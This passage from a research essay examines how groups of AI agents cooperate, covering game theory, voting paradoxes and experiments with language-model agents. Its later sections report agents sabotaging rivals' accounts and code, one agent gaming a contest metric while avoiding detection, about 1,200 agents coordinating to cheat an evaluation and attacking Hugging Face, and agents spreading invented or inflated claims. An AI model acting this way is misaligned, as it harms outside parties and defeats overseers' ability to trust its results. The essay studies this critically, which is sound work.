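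One objection is that a more capable agent could predict these reactions. Trivedi and colleagues reply that others also react to being predicted, which is one reason decades of financial modelling haven't made markets predictable. This is a good argument against perfect foresight, but an agent may need only a rough forecast to avoid the worst mistakes. Another objection is that competition will weed out uncooperative systems. Trivedi and colleagues answer that this requires repeated dealings with identifiable partners, and a way to build reputations and punish. Willis and colleagues' results support this answer, since cooperation collapsed in large groups that lacked most of these conditions.

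Some training methods account for other agents' learning. A naive learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed and adjusts to it, while an agent that uses "opponent shaping" also considers how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns.

This can produce cooperation between selfish agents. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small models on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. An agent faced another learning agent in half of its matches and a fixed strategy chosen at random in the other half. It wasn't told which, so it had to work out its partner's strategy during the match and adapt. The agents came to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting.

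Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to a kind of mutual extortion. A partner can easily exploit an agent that adapts to it, by rewarding the agent just enough to keep it cooperating while often defecting. When two agents that had learned to exploit their partners this way met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect.

An agent with this skill can also exploit agents that lack it. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a rule that an agent uses to change its strategy between matches. When an agent with this rule played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, both initially cooperated about half the time. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent with the trained rule in only 16.4%. When that agent played a copy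 of itself, both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. But during training, Lee and colleagues had rewarded each copy with the average of the two copies' payoffs, so this result doesn't show what purely selfish shaping would produce.

Language models can also learn to exploit their partners this way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), agents trained to shape their partners' learning exploited those partners in all three games tested, whatever strategy the partners started with. A population that mixes shapers and naive learners could therefore go through much exploitation before it reached cooperation, if it ever did. The experiments by Weis and Lee and their colleagues also involved only two agents at a time. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method that can handle more, but each member of a large group has less influence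 over what the others learn.

Skill at shaping also doesn't guarantee success when trust is the problem. Lee and colleagues entered their agent, trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, in a stag hunt tournament with the payoffs used above. It out-earned every opponent but came fifth of seven on total score. An agent can out-earn its partner in a stag hunt only by taking the hare and leaving the partner with nothing, which gives up the 4 that each could have had.

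## Can a group reach decisions that no coalition wants to overturn?

Most of the mechanisms described so far deter agents from defecting alone. Agents that act together can sometimes gain where a single agent couldn't, either by leaving to work as a separate group or by outvoting the rest.

### Subgroups that would do better alone

Suppose three agents together produce 1 unit of value, which they can divide however they like. Any two would produce v, and one alone would produce nothing. A division is in the core if no pair could get more by leaving, so any two agents' shares must add up to at least v. Each agent belongs to two of the three pairs, so adding the three conditions counts every share twice and gives 2 ≥ 3v. A stable division therefore exists only if v is at most 2/3, and equal shares then satisfy all three conditions.

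If v is 0.8, two agents that leave can get 0.4 each instead of 0.33. But their partnership isn't stable either. The agent left behind can offer one of them 0.5 and keep 0.3, and the agent this leaves out can then make its own offer. The three agents produce more together than any pair does, but no way of dividing what they produce keeps them together.

In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the condition under which a group of any size has a stable division. Their condition considers timetables in which each agent splits its time among several subgroups. All members of a subgroup give it the same share of their time, and it produces that share of its full-time output. A stable division exists if and only if no such timetable produces more than the whole group working together full-time. If each of the three agents spends half its time with each partner, the three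 pairs produce 1.5v in total. This is more than the whole group's output of 1 when v is above 2/3, so no stable division exists in that case.

Payments among the agents can't solve this problem, because any such payment is just another way of dividing the 1 unit. An outsider could solve it when v is 0.8 by adding 0.2, so that each agent gets 0.4. Keeping v low also works, but may be difficult with software, since two agents that leave can often take a copy of the group's shared records.

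In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents running 2024 models sort themselves into teams to answer questions. With a plain prompt, 41.8% of runs ended in an arrangement that no single agent said it wanted to leave. A prompt that took the agents through each team's skills and costs raised this to 73.2% and made their stated preferences more consistent. But the stability check covered only agents leaving one at a time. Under the paper's formula for a team's value, each agent would also have earned more than 0.5 alone and at most 0.2 in any team, so arrangements that were stable by the agents' stated preferences were not necessarily stable by their payoffs.

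### Majorities that overturn one another

Voting gives subgroups power even when they can't produce anything by themselves. Suppose three agents must choose which part of a program to fix first.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Login | Payments | Search |
| Agent 2 | Payments | Search | Login |
| Agent 3 | Search | Login | Payments |

Of three agents, two prefer login to payments, two prefer payments to search, and two prefer search to login. Whatever the group chooses, a majority would rather have something else. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Kenneth Arrow later proved more generally that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking meets five plausible conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. One condition is that the method must work for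 every possible combination of individual rankings.

If three agents rank three options at random, they produce a cycle 5.6% of the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that with random rankings, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. Real preferences are seldom random, so cycles should be rarer in practice. But even one language model can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when asked repeatedly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that such a model is switching between several internally consistent rankings.

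Whoever sets the order of votes can exploit a cycle. A chair that wants to fix login first can have the agents choose between payments and search, then between the winner (payments) and login. The order of discussion can matter too. In the model in *Let's Agree to Agree* (2022), agents with incomplete preferences follow the majority on each comparison as it comes up, and the chair can control the consensus by choosing which comparison comes first. In a system of AI agents, the program that hands out tasks may have this power.

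A few majority votes can also take a group far from where it started. Suppose three agents are dividing 100 hours of computing time, starting with 34 hours for agent 1 and 33 for each of the others. Agent 1 proposes 50 hours each for itself and agent 2, and both vote for this. Agent 1 then proposes 99 hours for itself and 1 for agent 3. Agent 3 now has nothing, so it votes yes, and the proposal passes.

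Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a sequence of majority votes on two or more issues can lead from any outcome to any other, if voters prefer outcomes closer to their own ideal and no outcome holds up against all the others. A group won't necessarily follow such a sequence. Agent 2, for example, would have voted against the first proposal if it had thought one step ahead.

### False votes and traded votes

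Agents can also misreport what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers voting rules that meet four conditions:

- The rule always picks a single winner and doesn't use chance.
- There are at least three options, and each of them can win.
- No agent is a dictator whose favourite always wins.
- Agents may rank the options in any order.

Under any such rule, an agent can sometimes get a result it prefers by voting dishonestly. Suppose two agents favour plan A, two favour plan B, and one favours C but prefers B to A. The plan with the most votes wins, and ties are broken alphabetically. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie and A wins, but C's supporter can make B win by voting for it instead.

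The theorem doesn't show that agents will find these opportunities. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test with 600 small elections in which a program checks every possible ballot, but they published only baselines and no results for language models.

Suppose a group decides which items on a list to adopt by voting on each one separately. If an agent's preference about one item never depends on which others are adopted, no single agent gains by voting dishonestly. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) builds on a 1991 proof of this and examines what coalitions can do.

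Coalitions can trade votes, for example. The table shows what each of three agents gains or loses if the group adopts item X or item Y.

| | Item X | Item Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | +3 | −1 |
| Agent 2 | −1 | +3 |
| Agent 3 | −3 | −3 |

If everyone votes honestly, both items fail by two votes to one. If agents 1 and 2 agree to support each other's item, both items pass. Agents 1 and 2 gain 2 each, and agent 3 loses 6.

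The trade is itself a prisoner's dilemma. If agent 1 breaks its promise, it gets 3 and agent 2 loses 1. The contracts, reputations and repeated dealings that can hold the group together can therefore also sustain a coalition against it.

### Groups that contradict themselves

A group that thinks together also needs consistent beliefs. Suppose three agents examine a piece of code and agree that it contains a security hole if and only if the code is faulty and outsiders can reach it.

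| | Is the code faulty? | Can outsiders reach it? | Is there a security hole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. If the group stores them in a shared record, an agent could use it to justify either patching the code or leaving it alone.

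List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that other procedures share this problem with majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, treats all members alike, and decides each question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question.

A group can avoid contradictions by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, but it may reach a conclusion that nobody supports. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works, and that the loss of pay is bearable, which together imply that the group should buy it. But each employee rejects one of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase.

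Voting on the premises also gives agents a new reason to lie. If agent 1 in the table wants the group to conclude that there is no hole, it can deny that the code is faulty, which changes the majority on that premise.

When the questions are factual, however, voting on the premises can be much more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Suppose there is a hole, and 101 agents each judge each premise correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right on both premises about 96% of the time. But an agent recognises the hole only if it gets both premises right, which happens 36% of the time, so a vote on the conclusion almost always fails.

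*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear how much these contradictions matter in practice. If three agents answered both premises at random, they would contradict themselves as a group in the way shown in the table about 9% of the time. A group that keeps long records has more chances to contradict itself, since each new decision must fit all the earlier ones. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes to cut taxes in January and to raise defence spending in June. By September, it may have to cut other spending whether or not a majority wants to.

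### What stable decisions cost

Cycles disappear if preferences line up along one dimension. Suppose three agents want to spend 2, 5 and 9 hours on testing, and each prefers totals closer to its own. Five hours wins a majority vote against any other number, because two agents would oppose any reduction and two would oppose any increase. If the group always adopts the middle proposal, no agent gains by misreporting its preference. Duncan Black studied such "single-peaked" preferences in 1948, and *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) cautions that preferences may not have this shape when other factors matter too. Cycles can return if the agents also disagree about which parts to test.

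List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, found a similar solution for beliefs. Majority judgments are consistent if the agents can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and those who say no are on the other.

Discussion before a vote might make agents' preferences more alike. In the simulations in *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), agents adjusted their rankings towards those of agents with similar views. Cycles became rarer if agents considered a wide enough range of views, but herding also reduced the number of different rankings in the population. A group that relies on its members' differences to catch errors could lose more from this than it gains from having fewer cycles.

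Supermajority rules prevent cycles by making decisions hard to change. A voter with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the three steps in a three-option cycle, so the three steps can't all have more than two thirds of the votes. With ten options, ruling out every cycle requires a threshold of more than 90%, which for ten agents means unanimity. A single agent could then block any change, however bad the current arrangement.

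Institutions can also limit what comes to a vote. Kenneth Shepsle showed in 1979 that a legislature can be stable if each committee controls one issue and members vote on one issue at a time. The middle position on each issue then wins. A majority may still prefer a package that changes two issues at once, but the rules keep that package off the agenda. The outcome is only as stable as the rules, and whoever assigns issues to committees gains power.

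Side payments let agents that care more about a decision compensate the others, but they don't always end a dispute. In the vote-trading example, agent 3 could pay agent 1 to vote honestly. Agent 2 could then make agent 1 a better offer, and no set of payments ends the bidding.

A group can also decide by lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes choosing the odds so that no alternative would beat the lottery, on average, in a majority vote. In the login example, each option gets a one-in-three chance. But once the group has drawn an option, two agents will prefer another one, so the decision holds only if they can't demand a new draw. Picking an agent at random and adopting its favourite removes any reason to lie, but it can pass over an option that everyone ranks a close second.

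The impossibility theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every combination of preferences or judgments, but a particular group may still avoid cycles, lying and contradictions. For example, the three agents that differ only over testing hours have a decision that no majority wants to overturn. Developers who choose their agents' goals can check in advance whether a stable decision exists, but they have less control over those goals when the agents work for different users.

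### Deliberation among language models

Groups of language models may rarely face majority cycles because their members tend to have similar preferences. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analysed 1,980 runs in which five agents considered a topic from a real citizens' assembly, such as climate policy or healthcare. In a survey taken before any discussion, the agents' views were only about a third as far apart as those of human participants. Even groups that mixed models from different developers had only about half the human level of diversity.

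The agents' discussions were as polite and well reasoned as human ones, but agents rarely defended incompatible positions. People's views moved closer together during deliberation, while the agents' views moved very slightly apart. In a pilot of 60 runs, Flechtner gave agents personas based on real participants, which made their starting views more diverse than people's. These agents came to agree more about the relevant considerations, but not about which policies they preferred. Easy agreement among similar agents is therefore weak evidence that they could settle a real conflict.

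Results are better when the question has a right answer. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that groups of small models made better judgments by discussing a question than by pooling their separate answers, provided the models came from different families.

Some agents struggle to agree even when they have no reason to prefer one outcome over another. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups to settle on any one of their members' starting numbers, with no reward for one number over another. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. In most failed runs, the agents ran out of time. With the larger of the two models tested, mentioning that saboteurs might be present lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

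Both models were small (Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters), and the larger one did far better, so these rates probably understate what current models can do. But the theory of computer networks shows that ordinary programs, given suitable rules for exchanging messages, can always agree if fewer than a third of them are faulty. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language-model agents can fail to agree even when the faulty share is well below a third. Groups that need reliable agreement may therefore do better to let a conventional program run the procedure.

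### Elected leaders and self-made laws

Elections can help agents manage a shared resource. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim, the simulation described earlier. In each of six cycles, four candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed policies, and the other agents elected one candidate as leader. Across three models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elections harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted 128.6% longer.

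The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because the groups without leaders also lacked the four agents with assigned personalities. Elections seem to have helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, the average total harvest was 179 with elections, 118 without leaders, 221 under a permanent leader who cared about both itself and the group, and 101 under a permanent competitive leader. Voters mostly chose cooperative candidates, but no agent had to follow the winner's policy. In groups with one candidate of each type, competitive candidates took more than twice as much per cycle as cooperative ones.

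Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, made the rules binding in a version called GovSim-SelfGovern. Each of its five agents needed 7 fish per round from a shared lake and had to draw on its savings if it fell short. Agents wrote laws as short programs, tested them and voted on them. Laws that won a majority took effect automatically and could limit catches, move fish between agents or exile a member. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, across 40 runs per condition with eight models.

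| Sustainable catch per round (35 needed) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5, after early abundance | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government raised survival by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when the lake had too few fish to feed everyone. The gain under abundance is also uncertain, because it was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

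In the harshest condition, a full lake could still feed four agents. A majority therefore had the power and a selfish reason to exile someone, and the exiled agents would have had reason to resist. Agents often proposed exile laws and then voted them down. Of 118 such laws whose previews named the agents to be exiled, 91 would have removed at least two, and only one of those 91 passed. Even agents that would have stayed voted for exile only 18% of the time.

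This restraint depended heavily on how the ballot presented the choice. Rehm varied when a single exile law would take effect. Agents approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named a victim, and 54.7% of the time when removal would come later and the ballot didn't show who would go. Most voters mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they hadn't overlooked it. In a separate test under the worst scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. A group that relies on such restraint for stability could therefore become unstable if the wording changed.

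Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised survival in the harshest condition to 15%, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. Giving agents more time to reason raised it to 27.5%, and every group that survived did so by removing members. A shared reserve of 100 fish also raised survival to 27.5%, but ten of the eleven surviving groups kept all five members, because the agents voted to share out the reserve. Like the outside subsidy in the three-agent example, the reserve provided the extra resources the group needed to stay together.

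## What have large groups of AI agents done when left to work together?

Most experiments described so far gave agents a short list of moves and fixed payoffs. Agents doing real work can do almost anything a computer allows, and nobody tells them in advance what counts as defecting. Evidence about groups of these agents comes mainly from Anthropic's experiments, an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, and the AI Village, a project that has kept a group of agents running since 2025.

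### Sharing a forum, a codebase and a machine

Anthropic's search for security flaws required little cooperation from its 45 agents. An agent that missed a flaw didn't damage the others' work, and agents gave up very little by sharing what they had learned. Under these conditions, the agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. A group running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, compared with 266 for Mythos Preview, so a shared forum doesn't guarantee that agents will find many flaws.

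Cooperation was harder when the agents had to build one thing together. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent worked on its own machine and submitted its changes to a shared codebase. If two agents changed the same part in incompatible ways, somebody had to reconcile the changes before either could be added. The number of pairs of agents that might clash rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 3,160 in a group of 80.

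Groups of 80 agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, submitted 876 and 980 sets of changes but abandoned most of them when they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a good deal of work on shared files. Measuring cooperation by the number of conflicts would have made the agents that avoided one another look about as cooperative as the ones that worked together.

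The agents had no conflicting interests here, so these were failures of coordination. Telling them which teams to form made little difference, as did appointing one agent as chief executive. All the games were poor because they didn't run at human speed and had baffling interfaces.

In the conflict over translating a program, the three agents had incompatible instructions because only one version could be used. Over four hours, the agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic ran this scenario 120 times per model and sorted the endings into force (one agent locks the others out), passivity (all but one give up), truce (all agree to a resolution) and no settlement. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or no settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

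In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. But some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached a truce only after one agent had locked the others out and then relented. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative, and can resort to force faster.

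If each agent cared only about its own translation, a truce in which all three stopped would not be a Nash equilibrium, because any agent could wait for the others to stop and then finish its own translation. Something else must have sustained the truces, such as respect for the other agents' instructions, deference to the humans, or fear that the fighting would resume. A four-hour experiment can't show how long any of these motives would last.

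In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest over whose version performed best. The agent writing in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losers accepted the result without any outside enforcement, but in doing so they abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

### An improvised organisation at OpenAI

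In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another through a message board that one agent had improvised, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They were trying to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

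The board began with one agent asking for help on a task it had found impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget arrived, and the first agent passed on its notes. The newcomer began handing out work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the result a "sprawling hierarchy", but it had more than one leader, and other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

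The agents also developed rules for sharing files and jobs. An agent could be the "owner" of a file or job, call a "hold" to stop others from acting, or "veto" a proposal. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed. The owner thanked it after coming back. In another case, an agent asked permission to email a stranger for access to data. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed.

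At other times the rules failed. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, too little time for anyone to reply. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its hold. It planned to restore its version and post a veto, but it had no way to fine or exclude the offender. When holds did work, it was because most agents chose to respect them.

Some conventions spread by imitation. As the board filled up and messages became hard to find, one agent set up a mailbox where others could write to it, but none ever did. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and told its peers how to use its mailbox. Other agents copied the practice, and one of their mailboxes eventually held 124 entries.

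Another weakness was that anyone could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, which let readers check that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. Signing prevents one agent from posing as another if readers check the signatures, but an agent with a bad record can still start again under a new key. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking its signature.

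Activity fell sharply after about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack whom the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face didn't lock out the remaining agents until the next day. Losing the coordinators probably contributed to the decline, but the group also lost many ordinary members, and the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring. Some cooperation continued, since the remaining agents invented the signatures.

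Agents also resumed cooperating after earlier interruptions. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had cleared an older message board by 6 July, and agents built another by a different method two days later. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the main board and adopted the practice of signing. As in Axtell's model of teams, the pattern lasted longer than the groups that formed it.

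Rao's *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* describes a dispute between people who see the incident as the beginnings of a machine civilisation and security specialists who see badly isolated software and exposed passwords. Wijk and colleagues give their own reasons for caution. They had six days to study some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident.

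### Why agents gave up their own scores

The board's projects often needed an agent to try something that could ruin its own task. Some agents volunteered. Others gave in to recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing budget left. One agent that had promised to run such an experiment tried to put it off for two hours, but went ahead after another urged it to "honor" its commitment because the result would "save hundreds". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra counts this altruism among the things she was most wrong about, and adds that the agents didn't free-ride.

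The agents' common interest is enough to explain much of the cooperation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A general way to cheat would have helped all the agents stuck on them, and one agent's success didn't lower another's score. An agent therefore lost almost nothing by sharing a discovery, as in Jha and colleagues' maze. An agent that believed its own task was impossible also had no better use for the rest of its budget, which may be why nobody saw any free-riding.

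The reasons agents gave for joining the attack fit this account. The table covers 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI system sorted their reasoning, and an agent could have several reasons. The investigators didn't have time to check the results closely.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
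| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the program it had to attack reset | 25 |
| Helping peers, or returning a favour | 21 |

A common interest doesn't explain why an agent would end its own run so that others could benefit. Many of the agents that did so thought they had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them for having seen an answer obtained by cheating. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment that would end its run raises the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. The agent gives up 0.02 expected passes, and the others gain one expected pass in total. The sacrifice is worthwhile if the agent values another's pass at more than 2% of its own. If the agent had a 50% chance of passing, it would have to value another's pass more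 than half as much as its own.

So even slight concern for others could have produced many of the sacrifices. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the scorer didn't make the check the agents feared, so some agents gave up a score they could have had. The agents' chances of success also don't explain every case. Some built tools that helped others but not their own task. One ended its run early with a very large budget left, though only after others pressed it and it decided that its own prospects were "near zero".

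Agents may have learned their concern for others in training. Agents trained on a shared reward learn to value another's pass as much as their own, which makes the sacrifice worth making even at a 50% chance of passing. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with copies of themselves through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents in training also learned to cooperate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and training then reinforced the habit. This makes it much less surprising that agents looked for one another. But learning to work with others on one task is different from learning to give up one's own task for a stranger's, which a reward shared across separate tasks would teach.

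The essay *Liquid intelligence* argues against this explanation using a small test in which Sol behaved only slightly differently from the much older GPT-4.1-nano when it played a public goods game with copies of itself. This is weak evidence because about 95% of the agents in the incident ran on a different, unreleased model. The behavior of the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment is a stronger objection. When its own turn came, it estimated the risk to its task at more than 10%, decided that the group would learn too little to justify that risk, and called the experiment off. An agent that valued hundreds of other agents' scores as much as its own would probably have gone ahead for a much smaller benefit.

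The agents may also have been following orders. Developers train models to follow instructions, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions. The agent that tried to delay its experiment had earlier reasoned that it "should obey" the collective. Obedience fits the cases in which a recruiter applied pressure, but not the earliest volunteers. They took up another agent's suggestion without being assigned to, and at least one described its action as altruistic.

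*Liquid intelligence* proposes instead that these agents do not clearly distinguish themselves from others, and so absorb another agent's text into their own work. But several agents explicitly weighed their own score against the group's, and some hesitated, which suggests that they could make this distinction.

The most plausible account combines these causes. A common interest explains most of the sharing. Agents had little expectation of passing on their own, so they had little to lose by making sacrifices, and training to cooperate and follow instructions made them willing to accept even that small loss. We can't tell from the transcripts how much each cause contributed, but researchers could test this with experiments. They could give some agents a good chance of passing on their own, remove the recruiters, or score agents against one another, and see whether the sacrifices continued.

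### Why a few days of cooperation don't establish an equilibrium

Cooperation is an equilibrium when no agent has a reason to deviate from it. The message board hardly tested this, because the agents weren't competing for a limited number of passes and so had nothing to gain by withholding a finding. If only the top tenth had passed, each agent would have had a reason to keep its best discoveries to itself, and the board might have filled with misleading advice.

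The threat of retaliation can't explain why agents cooperated when they did have something to lose. The folk theorem relies on agents expecting to meet again. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets were among the most generous. They passed on their notes and volunteered for dangerous experiments, although nobody could reward or punish them afterwards. Their cooperation came from dispositions they already had, which a developer could change in the next round of training.

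The group also faced no selection. Users in Willis and colleagues' simulation replaced generous agents with more selfish ones, but no user did so here. The group had little variety, since almost all its members ran on one model, and so did the newcomers. Most of the agents stopped for reasons outside the group, so it is unclear whether quarrels over broken holds would have grown or the agents would have found better ways to enforce holds.

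### The AI Village

The AI Village has run for much longer. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do, started it in 2025 with four agents working two hours a day. By mid-2026 it had 27 agents, each running a different model, working eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and memory file, and they all share a group chat. They spend one to three weeks on each goal, such as raising money for charity. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich (2026), who followed the Village as an outside observer, compares it to a field site. The Village has no control group, and its best-known episodes may not be typical.

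The agents readily divide up work, sometimes even when they are supposed to compete. In a 2025 contest to sell the most merchandise, agents from all the model families helped one another. Carrigan, in *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, quotes AI Digest's account of a computer game contest in which agents announced the games they were beating and others switched to those games. The agents that switched scored more than they would have alone. The Village team's essay *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* reports that in 2026 competing agents sometimes worked together and sometimes didn't, and the team doesn't yet know why.

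The agents don't divide the work evenly, or always well. *AIs finetune their own leader* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes a project in which agents had to fine-tune an open-source model to lead them. The GPT and Claude Opus agents did the work, while Gemini got distracted and Kimi mostly encouraged the others. The group chose a model too small to navigate the Village, until the organisers asked the agents to use the most capable one available, Kimi K2.6.

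An election early in 2026 didn't produce strong leadership either. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, a summary written by an AI model, reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 won a run-off after a three-way tie. The agents then spent three days repairing a text game, and each of four rounds of fixes introduced new faults. Meanwhile, the GPT agents worked separately on infrastructure for the election. The Village team considers DeepSeek-V3.2 the bossiest of its agents and the one that most often deceives others, so the vote didn't screen out an untrustworthy candidate.

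AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that agents from spring 2025 invented contacts and gave up in despair, while those from the following winter stayed on task and recovered from setbacks. But better agents haven't always made a more successful group. The 2025 agents raised about $2,000 for charity with people taking part in their chat, but a May 2026 report on the project's blog, AI Village, was headed "More capable AI, less money raised". Kozobarich found that the agents in a recent fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders put more effort into proving that their campaign was genuine than into reaching donors, partly because their rules barred them from contacting strangers.

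Errors last longer in the Village than its members' ability would suggest. After every 40 actions, an agent condenses what it has done into its memory file, and it later condenses the file itself. The file may keep the conclusion that the agent checked a document but lose its doubts about the check. Other agents then read the claim and build on it. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, every agent came to believe the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours. When three agents repeat a claim, they may all be relying on one agent's guess, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than the third bearing on Hutchins's ship, which caught mistakes because somebody had taken it separately.

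Groups of agents can find it difficult to correct a false belief even when they have the evidence. In a game where some agents had to sabotage a shared project in secret, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced logs showing the time of the message, but Sonnet kept denying it, others couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information. Another time, the agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When the organisers told them so, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them.

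False claims also grew as agents passed them on. During a project to reduce poverty, agents built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, which the charity Heifer International politely rejected. The agents recorded the reply as a sign of approval. By the end of the project, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

Group punishment had the same problem. In the sabotage game, DeepSeek mistook bad spacing in GPT-5's code for a secret message, and the agents voted GPT-5 out. They also voted out Claude Code after a technical fault. An organiser explained the next day that the fault had been real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one of them recorded that Claude Code had lied about the fault.

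The agents try to preserve what they learn by writing guides for newcomers and lists of lessons, and they can search the Village's whole history. But Kozobarich found that they seldom go back to these records and often rediscover the same lessons. She cites an experiment called TerraLingua, in which agents' written records made knowledge more stable only when later agents reused and revised them. A group can therefore lose knowledge as members come and go, even if it keeps complete records.

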